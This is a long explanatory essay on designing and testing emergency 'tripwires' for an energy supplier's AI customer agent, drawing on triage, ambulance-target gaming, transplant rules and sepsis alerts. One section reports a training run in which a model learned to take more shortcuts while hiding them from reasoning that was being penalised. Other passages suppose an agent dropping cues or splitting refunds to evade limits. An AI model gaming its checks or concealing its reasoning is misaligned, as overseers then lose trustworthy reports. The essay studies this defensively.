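For *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, Pather, Mash and van Hoving (2025) interviewed 20 senior clinicians at 15 South African hospitals and health centres. Nurses there colour-code patients by urgency. Orange patients should see a doctor within ten minutes, yellow within an hour and green within four hours, but at one hospital green patients often waited 16 hours or more. Some patients had worked out that complaining of collapse, chest pain, palpitations or breathlessness would get them rated yellow or orange. One clinician described patients who arrived slumped in a wheelchair and moved to an ordinary chair as soon as the nurse had rated them.

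These are clinicians' impressions, and the study didn't count how many patients exaggerated. Staff at one facility believed that 60% of their patients classed as yellow were really green, but that figure includes nurses' honest mistakes, so it doesn't show how common gaming was.

Gary Ludwig, then a deputy fire chief in Memphis, made a similar complaint about scripted ambulance dispatch in a column for Firehouse, an American trade magazine. He wrote that some frequent callers say yes to almost every question because they know it brings a fast response. One reported chest pain, breathlessness and a history of heart disease before the dispatcher had finished asking. Ludwig gives no numbers either, and some frequent callers are seriously ill.

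Even if the supplier hasn't measured how often customers exaggerate, it can work out how much exaggeration it could accept under its gas rule. The rule causes 38 handoffs a week, of which 18 are real reports. If another 100 customers a week mentioned gas just to reach a person, the share of real reports would fall from 47% to 13%. That is still far above the 1% threshold, and finding each real report would cost about £38. With one adviser taking all handoffs, the average wait would rise only from about 2.9 to 3.7 minutes.

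About 1,140 extra handoffs a week would fill all of the adviser's time, but it would take about 1,760 false gas reports to make the rule no longer worth keeping. The adviser would probably stop taking gas reports seriously well before either point.

Other people avoid the trigger because they don't want a stranger involved. A customer who is thinking about suicide may write only that the debt "won't matter soon", fearing that a plainer message would bring the police. A parent with no heating may not mention the baby. In a related case from Pather and colleagues' interviews, a small group of patients stayed away from their local clinic because a nurse there might know them. One clinician mentioned a patient with gonorrhoea whose aunt worked at the clinic. These patients could go to the hospital instead, but a customer with only one energy supplier may leave out the fact that would set off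 the tripwire.

Exaggeration causes false alarms, which the supplier can count, but withheld information causes misses, which the supplier will find only by reviewing cases the agent closed. The agent can make customers less likely to withhold information by telling them, truthfully, who will read their answer and what will happen next. It can also give a crisis line's number to anyone whose message is worrying, even if they haven't mentioned suicide.

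Keeping the triggers secret would be a poor defence. Customers who often contact the supplier would learn them anyway, while someone reporting their first gas leak would not know what to say. One rural hospital in the Western Cape publicised how its triage worked to the community, and a clinician there thought this had helped.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Few managed it until 2002, when the government made the target part of a published star rating. Services with no stars were publicly labelled as failing, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31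 met it in 2004–05.

Some of the improvement was false. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" response times, changing some from just over eight minutes to just under. Inspectors found this because the number of responses normally tails off unevenly as the minutes pass, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. They used the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict how many should fall in the following minute. In most of the services with a marked break, the actual number was outside the range that chance would explain. One service had a spike at every minute because its staff rounded the times, so a spike was not always a sign of gaming.

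Even the largest corrections improved a service's figures by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so most of the gain was real. A supplier that dropped all its targets for fear of gaming would probably lose more than it gained.

Ambulance services could also decide which calls belonged in category A. Bevan and Hood (2006), in a study of targets and gaming in English health care, report that the category's share of emergency calls ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected an ambulance to arrive in time. Inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but differences that large mean the services were not applying the same definition. Bevan and Hood also found that some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases that counted as category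 A.

The target also led to waste. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes ambulance services sending several vehicles to one call to be sure that one arrived within eight minutes. One in four vehicles was stood down before it arrived.

The time limits suggested earlier for the supplier's handoffs have the same weakness. An adviser with two minutes to accept a gas report can click "accept" and read it later. When English hospitals had four hours to deal with each emergency patient, some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the limit. In 2004–05 the hospitals' official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. The supplier should therefore also time the first useful action, such as ringing the customer, and ask some customers what happened.

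Staff may skew a rating even when they have no target to meet. Clinicians in the Western Cape said nurses sometimes rated a patient yellow or orange because they knew the patient, or because somebody was upset or had waited a very long time.

### Heart patients and the balloon pump

Staff can also game a rule by changing what they do, without writing down anything false. American transplant centres did this after the country changed how it ranks adults waiting for a heart.

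In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the heart transplant waiting list, introduced six levels of urgency. Patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump went into status 2, the second most urgent. The pump, a balloon on a catheter that inflates and deflates inside the aorta to help the heart, is easier to insert than other qualifying devices. According to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), 13% of patients had a balloon pump at transplant before the change and nearly 40% did afterwards.

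In the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Colvin, Smith and colleagues count only patients whose sole support was a balloon pump or ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. These patients received 8.8% of transplants in 2017 and 33.1% in 2019.

The balloon pump had been a reasonable cue when the committee chose it. In the data available in 2016, patients with one died on the waiting list about as often as patients who qualified for status 2 in other ways. In the three years after the change, their death rate was closer to that of status 3. Doctors were now using the pump in patients who were less ill, as people had warned they would during two rounds of public comment in 2016. The committee had made the criteria stricter in response, but not strict enough to prevent this.

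At least some of the increase came from the new rule itself rather than from gaming. The rule moved patients with a pump up the list, so they would have received a larger share of the hearts even if no doctor had changed a treatment. Carmack reports that 65% to 83% of 2,206 balloon-pump listings would have failed a stricter test, which required doctors to show that drug treatment had not worked. But the old rule didn't require that evidence, so failing the stricter test doesn't show that a patient didn't need the pump.

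The policy may also have been beneficial overall. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that, among high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO, fewer died or deteriorated while waiting after the change, and three-year survival was about the same.

OPTN's board approved the stricter test in December 2023, but it did not take effect until September 2025. Federal review of the new data collection caused the delay, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). Colvin and colleagues report that the number of transplant recipients with an Impella, a small pump usually inserted through an artery, rose from 4 in 2021 to 1,103 in 2024, though part of that rise came from changes in how the database classified the devices. The number with balloon pumps fell from 952 to 791. The committee had expected doctors to switch devices, so it applied the new test to similar devices as well as to the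 balloon pump. A supplier that tightens its gas rule should likewise check whether reports of medical equipment start to rise.

### When training penalises what a model writes

An agent can learn to avoid a trigger without anyone intending it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

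| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Of the 100, 11 were unmentioned, and of the 126, 46 were. An auditor who counted only the terms would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter.

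This was a small run and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

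The supplier could make the same mistake by training its agent to produce fewer false alarms. The agent might get better at telling a blocked drain from a gas leak, or it might learn to stop listing the smell as a cue. Either would reduce handoffs, so the weekly handoff count would not show which had happened. The supplier should therefore exclude from the training score the cue list, the agent's stated confidence and anything else the tripwire reads. It can then judge the trained agent by the emergencies reviewers find in cases the agent closed.

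### Why refusing to believe customers is dangerous

One defence is to ask for a second cue that is harder to fake. Transplant centres must now show that drugs to strengthen the heartbeat failed before they inserted the pump. To keep the patient in status 2, they must show every 14 days that they tried and failed to wean the patient off it. The rule exempts emergencies and patients in whom the drugs cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

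For a customer who claims to depend on medical equipment, the second cue might be an entry on the supplier's register or the name of the hospital that provided it. But requiring two cues means missing more real cases, as it did with fractures in the back-pain studies. For example, a customer who came home from hospital yesterday with an oxygen machine won't be on the register yet.

Vital signs are harder to fake than chest pain, but clinicians in the Western Cape interviews thought some triage errors came from nurses relying on them too much. They told many stories of patients rated green who died in the waiting area or after being sent home. One young patient with stomach cramps was rated green, gave up waiting, went to a family doctor, and was dead on arrival back at the hospital the same day.

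Suppose 20 customers a week tell the supplier that they depend on medical equipment, and half of them are lying to avoid being cut off. Believing a false claim costs £50 in adviser time and delayed disconnection. Rejecting a true one costs £50,000 on average, because some of these customers could die.

| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent believes it | Supplier loses £50 | Supply stays on |
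| Agent refuses it | Supplier loses nothing | Average loss of £50,000 |

At these costs, refusing a claim makes sense only if there is less than one chance in 1,000 that it is true. Suppose the agent is good at spotting lies, and refuses 80% of the false claims but only 5% of the true ones. It would save £400 a week by refusing eight false claims. It would also refuse one true claim every two weeks, at an average cost of £25,000 a week. To break even, it could refuse no more than one true claim in 1,250.

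Writing in again may not help the genuine customer, since another copy of the same model would probably refuse her too. She may also learn to exaggerate next time, which would make honest messages harder to recognise.

A second cue is still useful for deciding what happens after the handoff, rather than whether to hand off. The agent should accept the claim and keep the supply on, and an adviser can check the register or ring the customer over the next few days. If the claim is false, the supplier has lost £50. Similarly, doctors in the Western Cape often realised that a patient's complaint didn't match the urgency rating, but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue.

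Allowing exceptions creates another problem, because people will use them. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that centres now request exceptions for about 30–40% of heart listings, and that reviewers approve more than 95% of the requests. It also notes that patients listed by exception are less likely to die while waiting than those who meet the standard criteria. The supplier should let advisers make exceptions immediately, since a delay could be fatal, but it should review a sample every week and tighten the criteria if most of those exceptions were unnecessary.

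### Judging actions instead of descriptions

A tripwire on an action, such as the supplier's block on disconnections, is harder to game because it does not depend on how the agent or the customer describes the case. Automated checks that ignore the agent's explanations are harder to game for the same reason.

People and agents can also game a tripwire based on actions if the action takes little effort or risk compared with the reward, as with the balloon pump. The transplant committee did not extend its stricter test to devices that require major surgery, because it judged them too invasive for doctors to use just to move a patient up the list. The supplier's agent could similarly avoid a tripwire on refunds above £200 by paying two refunds of £150, so the limit should apply to the total paid to a customer over a month.

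This defence does not help when a customer reports a gas leak or talks of suicide, because the supplier can usually judge only from what the customer writes.

### An ordinary way to reach a person

Many people exaggerate because the emergency route is the only one that works. Clinicians in Pather and colleagues' study named poor access to ordinary care as one of the main reasons people with minor problems came to emergency departments. Many clinics closed at 4 p.m. and at weekends, an appointment could take four to eight weeks, and many workers lost a day's pay to attend. The clinicians wanted clinics to open in the evenings and on Saturdays, but the study didn't test whether this would reduce exaggeration. They also thought that treating minor problems in emergency departments might encourage people to come back.

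The supplier can offer every customer a button to talk to a person, with no reason required and an honest estimate of the wait. Those requests should go into a queue separate from gas reports. If the 100 customers who would otherwise have mentioned gas use the button instead, each still costs about £5 in staff time, but none delays a real gas report. That queue has to move reasonably fast, though, because a customer who faces a three-day wait will still be tempted to mention gas.

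Some customers will go on raising false alarms. Ludwig found that connecting frequent 911 callers with social agencies that could help them worked best. An adviser could ring a customer who has made several false gas reports to find out what the real problem is. Meanwhile, the agent should treat the customer's next report like any other, because it could still be a real leak.

### Counting handoffs without rewarding them

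The supplier has to count handoffs to staff the queue, but nobody's pay should depend on the number. A manager with a bonus for fewer handoffs could narrow the definition of a gas report, much as ambulance services could choose what to put in category A. A software vendor paid for each case closed without a human has a reason to make the agent less cautious, and a contractor paid for each handoff has the opposite incentive.

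It is better to reward something closer to the tripwire's purpose. Bevan and Hamblin suggest judging ambulance services partly by how many cardiac arrest patients have their heartbeat restored. If response times improved but that figure did not, somebody should ask how the service achieved those times. The equivalent measure for the supplier is the share of all emergencies, including those the agent missed, that advisers dealt with properly.

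Someone outside the team should do the scoring. Bevan and Hood point out that much of the data behind the English star ratings came from the organisations being rated, and that nobody audited it systematically. If the supplier's own handoff team decides which missed cases counted as emergencies, it has the same opportunity to improve its own figures as the ambulance staff who corrected their response times.

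## Testing a tripwire before it is used

So far, we have assumed that the supplier knows its tripwire catches 90% of emergencies and leaves 95% of routine cases alone. A real supplier would have to measure both figures, preferably before any customer's safety depended on them, by running the tripwire on cases whose right answers are already known and counting the errors. Carelessly chosen cases or answers can make a poor tripwire look excellent.

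### Deciding which cases needed a human

Reviewers need a written definition of an emergency before they open the first case. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and suggests that the lowest rate may reflect a definition limited to harmful errors. The supplier might define an emergency as any case where a trained adviser, reading the messages as they arrived, would have wanted a person to act that day.

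The reviewers should not know whether the tripwire fired. If they can see that it did not fire on a message about a "funny smell", they may decide that the customer probably meant the drains and count a miss as a correct result. The supplier therefore has to cut each record off before any handoff, because an adviser's reply would show that the tripwire had fired. Weilnhammer and colleagues used similar blinding when two of them classified 240 free-text chatbot recommendations. Neither knew which chatbot had written a recommendation, which case it concerned, or how the other person and an automated judge had classified it. The two agreed with each other 83% of the time and with the automated judge 82% of the time, which is a good reason to trust the judge with the remaining recommendations.

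Experts often disagree about how urgent a case is. In the same study, 50 clinicians rated the 112 psychiatric cases, with five to eight ratings per case. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same urgency only 63% of the time. The researchers called a case clear if at least 75% of its ratings agreed, and 50 cases did not meet that threshold. Dropping those cases would have removed 45% of the test, including most of what makes triage difficult. The chatbots' measured miss rate also depended on the standard used. They missed 5.5% of emergencies judged by the urgency each case was written to have, but 8.1% judged by the clinicians' ratings.

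The supplier can have two people rate every case and a third settle disagreements. Disputed cases, such as a gas smell that "comes and goes", should stay in the test with their results reported separately. The test should also include cases in which the tripwire crashed or timed out. Weilnhammer and colleagues could not recover answers for five emergency trials, and counting these as errors would have raised the miss rate from 5.5% to 6.7%.

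A test set may contain a far larger share of emergencies than a normal week does. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 cases needed immediate care in an emergency department. If the emergencies and non-emergencies in such a set are each typical, the supplier can use it to estimate sensitivity and specificity, but not the share of handoffs that will be necessary, because that share depends on how common emergencies are in normal use.

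### Checking the cases the agent closed

Verification bias arises when reviewers check the cases a test flagged more thoroughly than the ones it passed. Over ten weeks, the supplier's agent handles 100,000 cases. The tripwire catches 450 of the 500 emergencies and misses 50. What the supplier concludes depends on where it looks:

| Cases the supplier checks | Catches found | Misses counted | Apparent sensitivity |
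|---|---|---|---|
| Handoffs only | 450 | 0 | 100% |
| Handoffs and complaints, if one missed customer in five complains | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| Handoffs and a random tenth of closed cases | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| The same sample, with each miss counted ten times | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Only the last row is right. Reviewers who read a tenth of the closed cases find about a tenth of the misses, so each miss they find represents about ten. The Sydney back-pain study did not need this adjustment because it followed all of its patients for a year, including those whose clinicians had suspected nothing.

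The weighted estimate is correct on average but imprecise, because it depends on finding about five cases. Five cases could turn up by chance with as few as 16 misses or as many as 117, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 97%.

The supplier can find more misses with the same amount of reading. Suppose it runs an oversensitive filter over the closed cases, which flags a tenth of them and includes 40 of the 50 misses. If reviewers read half of the flagged cases and one in 18 of the others, they will find about 21 misses instead of five. To estimate the total, they then count each miss from the flagged group twice and each of the others 18 times. Reviewers will rarely find a miss among the unflagged cases, but they should still read some of them, because that group includes any customer whose wording gets past both the tripwire and the filter.

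### How many emergencies a test needs

If a tripwire misses a share *m* of emergencies, the chance that it catches *n* independent ones in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A tripwire that misses 5% of emergencies would catch 60 in a row about 5% of the time, so a test with no misses in 60 emergencies cannot rule out a miss rate of about 5%. In general, the highest miss rate that remains plausible after *n* emergencies with no misses is roughly 3/*n*.

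| Emergencies tested | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Cases to review at a base rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 12,000 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 12,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 8 | 4.8% | 60,000 |

The supplier handles 12,000 cases in a little over eight days, but someone has to read them. If each case takes a minute to read and staff time costs the same as for a handoff, reading 12,000 cases would cost about £10,000, and reading 60,000 would cost about £50,000.

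The larger test is also less likely to reject a good tripwire. One that misses only 2% of emergencies has a 30% chance of catching all 60 in the smaller test, so a rule that allows no misses would usually reject it. With 300 emergencies, the supplier could allow eight misses and still rule out a miss rate above 5%, and the same tripwire would pass about 85% of the time.

Even when a small test does find misses, it also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. The two-stage check on Claude Code missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions, but its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. At those rates, a tripwire would miss about 5 to 15 customers in the supplier's 50 weekly emergencies.

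These calculations assume that each case provides separate evidence, which repeated cases do not. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 415 emergency trials by giving 28 cases to 15 chatbots. Treating the trials as independent would give an interval of about 4% to 8% around the 5.5% miss rate. The researchers allowed for the repetition and got 1.8% to 15.9%, because several chatbots can miss the same difficult case. Similarly, if the supplier tests 60 rewordings of one gas report, it learns mainly how the tripwire handles that report.

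### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health chatbot, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They tested these 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care such as a lack of transport. This produced 960 responses. They instructed the chatbot to choose one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

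Only 64 of the 960 responses concerned clear emergencies, and these came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma. When a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. The under-triage rate across all six emergencies is 17%. According to the published *Peer Review File*, the referee also objected that the researchers had not really tested the model 960 times if the variations hardly changed its answers.

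The finding about relatives applies to borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable. In clear cases, reassurance had no significant effect. In the borderline cases, reassurance from a friend or relative raised the share of answers that differed from the chatbot's baseline answer from 3.3% to 13.3%, a fourfold increase. The odds ratio is higher, at 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), because it compares answers within the same case. Of the 32 answers that changed with reassurance, 30 were still acceptable. Of all 40 changed answers, including the eight that changed without reassurance, only 21 moved towards less urgent care.

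The crisis messages are the more worrying result for a designer of tripwires. ChatGPT Health should show a banner with a crisis line when a user may be at risk of suicide. The researchers tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 versions. For one man who had thought of a specific method, it appeared in all 16 responses when he gave no test results but in none of the 16 when he added normal ones. A patient with no method in mind got it in 23 of 32 responses. The supplier can check for the same fault by adding irrelevant details, such as a meter reading, to its gas reports to see whether the tripwire still fires.

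In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues asked how much of the 52% came from the test's format. For the first version, published in March, they ran 17 scenarios of their own on five other models. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on patient-style messages than with an exam-style prompt, and the researchers attributed much of the failure to making the models answer with a letter.

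Their October revision narrowed that conclusion. They had now run the original 60 cases on six models, varying both the wording of the message and the form of the answer:

| Message | Answer | Correct, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
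| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time the models did worst when they answered patients freely, but every free-text answer that counted as a miss advised the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The automated judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored many of these answers as C. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D every time.

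The right answer for the asthma patient is also in dispute. Three physicians agreed on D in the original study, but the physician who audited the replication did not think D was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. One physician's opinion does not settle the matter, but 28 of the original 33 misses depend on that label.

Ramaswamy and colleagues show that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health often recommended less urgent care than three physicians wanted in two developing emergencies, and that its crisis banner was erratic. Their results do not establish that it misses half of all emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that changing only the form of the answer can more than double a measured miss rate. Because the models gave a new answer each time, this replication cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges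 scored it. It also tested models other than ChatGPT Health and omitted the relatives' reassurance and the crisis banner, so it does not test those findings.

Neither study let the model ask a question and get a reply. In the replication, 60% of free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that the model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice.

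Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. Before publication, they told the referee that letter answers made scoring reproducible, but accepted that this format hid the hedged advice a chatbot might normally give. They also argued that real users' incomplete messages would probably lead to worse results. OpenAI responded, according to Pulse Today, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The researchers plan to test updated versions of the product, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

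The supplier can avoid much of this argument by scoring whether each case reaches an adviser, because nobody then has to translate a paragraph of advice into a letter. But the supplier has to test the whole agent, with the prompts and tools that customers will encounter, not just the underlying model.

### When members of the public do the typing

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 1,300 members of the public to work through medical scenarios with one of three language models or with any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and the right level of care about 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and the right level of care less than 45% of the time, no better than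 the group that chose its own sources.

The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The gap matters more than the percentages, because even a stronger model lacks the information a user leaves out. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that people in such studies under-report their symptoms and misapply correct advice. Bean and colleagues also found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people.

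The same gap could cause the supplier's tripwire to miss many emergencies even if it tests well. Suppose the agent hands over 95% of emergencies once the customer has mentioned the danger, but only 70% of customers mention it. The tripwire then catches about 67% of emergencies. Improving the agent's recognition from 95% to 99% would add about three percentage points, while a better question that got 85% of customers to mention the danger would add about 14. A test on written cases that already mention the danger would detect only the smaller improvement.

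### Four steps to release

The supplier can test its tripwire in four steps, each closer to normal use. It should write down the pass marks before seeing any results. Suppose it will accept a miss rate of up to 15% overall, but only 5% for customers who report a smell of gas. It might then set these marks:

| Step | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 60,000 past cases, with about 300 emergencies | At most 34 emergencies missed, including at most 1 of about 108 gas reports, and at most 6% of routine cases handed over |
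| Simulated conversations | 50 with scripted customers and 50 with members of the public, each hiding an emergency | At least 45 of each 50 handed over |
| Silent running | Two weeks, with about 100 emergencies | At most 15 emergencies missed |
| Limited release | A tenth of cases for four weeks, with about 20 emergencies | No clearly stated danger missed, and at least 16 emergencies dealt with properly |

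The supplier can measure the miss rate most precisely on recorded cases. A tripwire passes if it misses at most 34 of 300 emergencies, which rules out a true miss rate above 15%. A tripwire with a true miss rate of 10% would pass about four times in five. If the tripwire fails and engineers change it, the supplier should test the new version on new cases.

**Simulated conversations** test whether the agent asks the right questions. Each should begin with an ordinary request, such as more time to pay, and the scripted customer should mention the oxygen machine only if the agent asks. Heerschap and colleagues recommend simulation closer to deployment, partly because it shows whether a tool asks enough questions and writes a usable summary for the clinician. The laypeople who rated their tools were young, healthy graduate students. The supplier should recruit older customers and people who use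 medical equipment at home. The tests should also include ordinary billing conversations, to check that the extra questions do not cause too many handoffs.

In **silent running**, the tripwire processes live cases while staff make all the decisions without seeing its output. Reviewers examine every case where staff and the tripwire disagree, plus a sample of the others, because both can overlook the same message. A tripwire that misses 10% of emergencies would pass this step 96% of the time, while one that misses 25% would pass about 1% of the time. The step can therefore detect a serious failure on current cases but would usually miss a small one. It also cannot test the agent's questions, because staff ask their own.

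**Limited release** is the first time the agent acts alone on real cases. It tests the whole process, including whether advisers open the handoffs in time and respond usefully. It is a poor way to measure the miss rate because, with only five emergencies a week, collecting 60 would take 12 weeks. Staff should read every closed case on the day the agent closes it, which takes about 16 hours a week. If the agent has closed a clear report of a gas smell, they should ring the customer and pause the release until someone has found out why the agent closed it.

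## Watching for drift after release

A tripwire that passes its tests in March may miss far more emergencies by November, even if nobody has touched its rule. Drift is any such change over time in how well a tripwire performs. At the energy supplier it could have five causes:

- **The cases change.** A hard winter brings more customers without heating, or a takeover brings thousands of new accounts with no medical notes.
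- **The wording changes.** Customers may start letting an AI assistant write for them, and "I can't breathe without my machine" may arrive as "I have a medical dependency".
- **The model or its prompt changes.** Models already differ widely when they rate the same triage conversations.
- **Exceptions pile up.** Each one looks sensible, like each command a developer adds to the list that a coding agent may run without asking. If ten exceptions each remove 2% of the remaining catches, a sensitivity of 90% falls to about 74%.
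- **Advisers change how they respond.** After months of false alarms they may skim handoffs that they used to read.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) separates data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the right response to the same input changes. A report of "My boiler has stopped" can wait a few days in July but may be an emergency in January, so the supplier's agent faces some concept drift every year.

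Drift can also be slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score passes a cutoff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

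*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The alert fired in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The likelihood ratio was about 1.9, which would be poor for a red flag. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

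Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63 at Michigan, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned partly to predict what clinicians had already noticed.

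The alerts missed two thirds of the cases. Drift was probably not the cause, because the data begin soon after the model's release. The hospital could have counted its alerts every week without discovering how many cases they missed.

The alerts did change when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted them around each health system's first case:

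| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, but this cannot fully explain the change because the number of alerts also rose. Removing 3,525 patients who never triggered an alert would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to only 14%. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been false alarms or signs of real deterioration.

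Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. Doctors and nurses were still watching the patients, so the hospital could do without the alert for a while. The supplier can't do the same, because switching off its tripwire would leave the agent to handle gas leaks alone. If handoffs become unmanageable and the supplier pauses the tripwire, it also has to take the affected cases away from the agent.

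Michigan later turned the alerts back on and used the original model until it adopted Epic's second version in late 2024. Epic had released that version in 2022, with Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reporting that the company had also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. They set the cutoff at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

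| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff needed (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a hospital like Michigan that used Emory's cutoff would miss many more patients. The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model gives no reliable score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower sensitivity to 42%.

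An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget in 2026 that hospitals can fit the current model to their own patients, which addresses the variation between sites. But all four hospitals in the table had already done so, and their results still differed this much. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Telephone triage during the pandemic

NHS 111 had to triage callers for COVID-19, a disease unknown a few months earlier. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) followed 40,261 callers in Yorkshire and the surrounding area between March and June 2020. Of the callers who died or needed organ support within 30 days, triage sent 74.2% for urgent care, with a specificity of 61.5%. On 2 June the service updated its script to include loss of taste or smell as a symptom.

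| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | 36,124 | 4,137 |
| Died or needed organ support | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Sensitivity | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Specificity | 62.7% | 51.5% |
| Sent for urgent care | 38% | 49% |

At the later base rate, this means about 37 more false alarms for each extra serious case caught. The new symptom may not have caused the change, because the callers were changing too and only 98 of the later callers had a serious outcome. If the service had tracked only the share of callers it sent for urgent care, it would have seen the rise in workload but not the gain in sensitivity.

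*Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* (2022), by the same team, covers 999 calls about suspected COVID-19 in the same region. Sensitivity was 95% and specificity 17.2%. The protocol was different, and the callers were nearly four times as likely to die or need organ support. Likewise, the supplier can't assume that its web chat results will hold if it puts the agent on the telephone.

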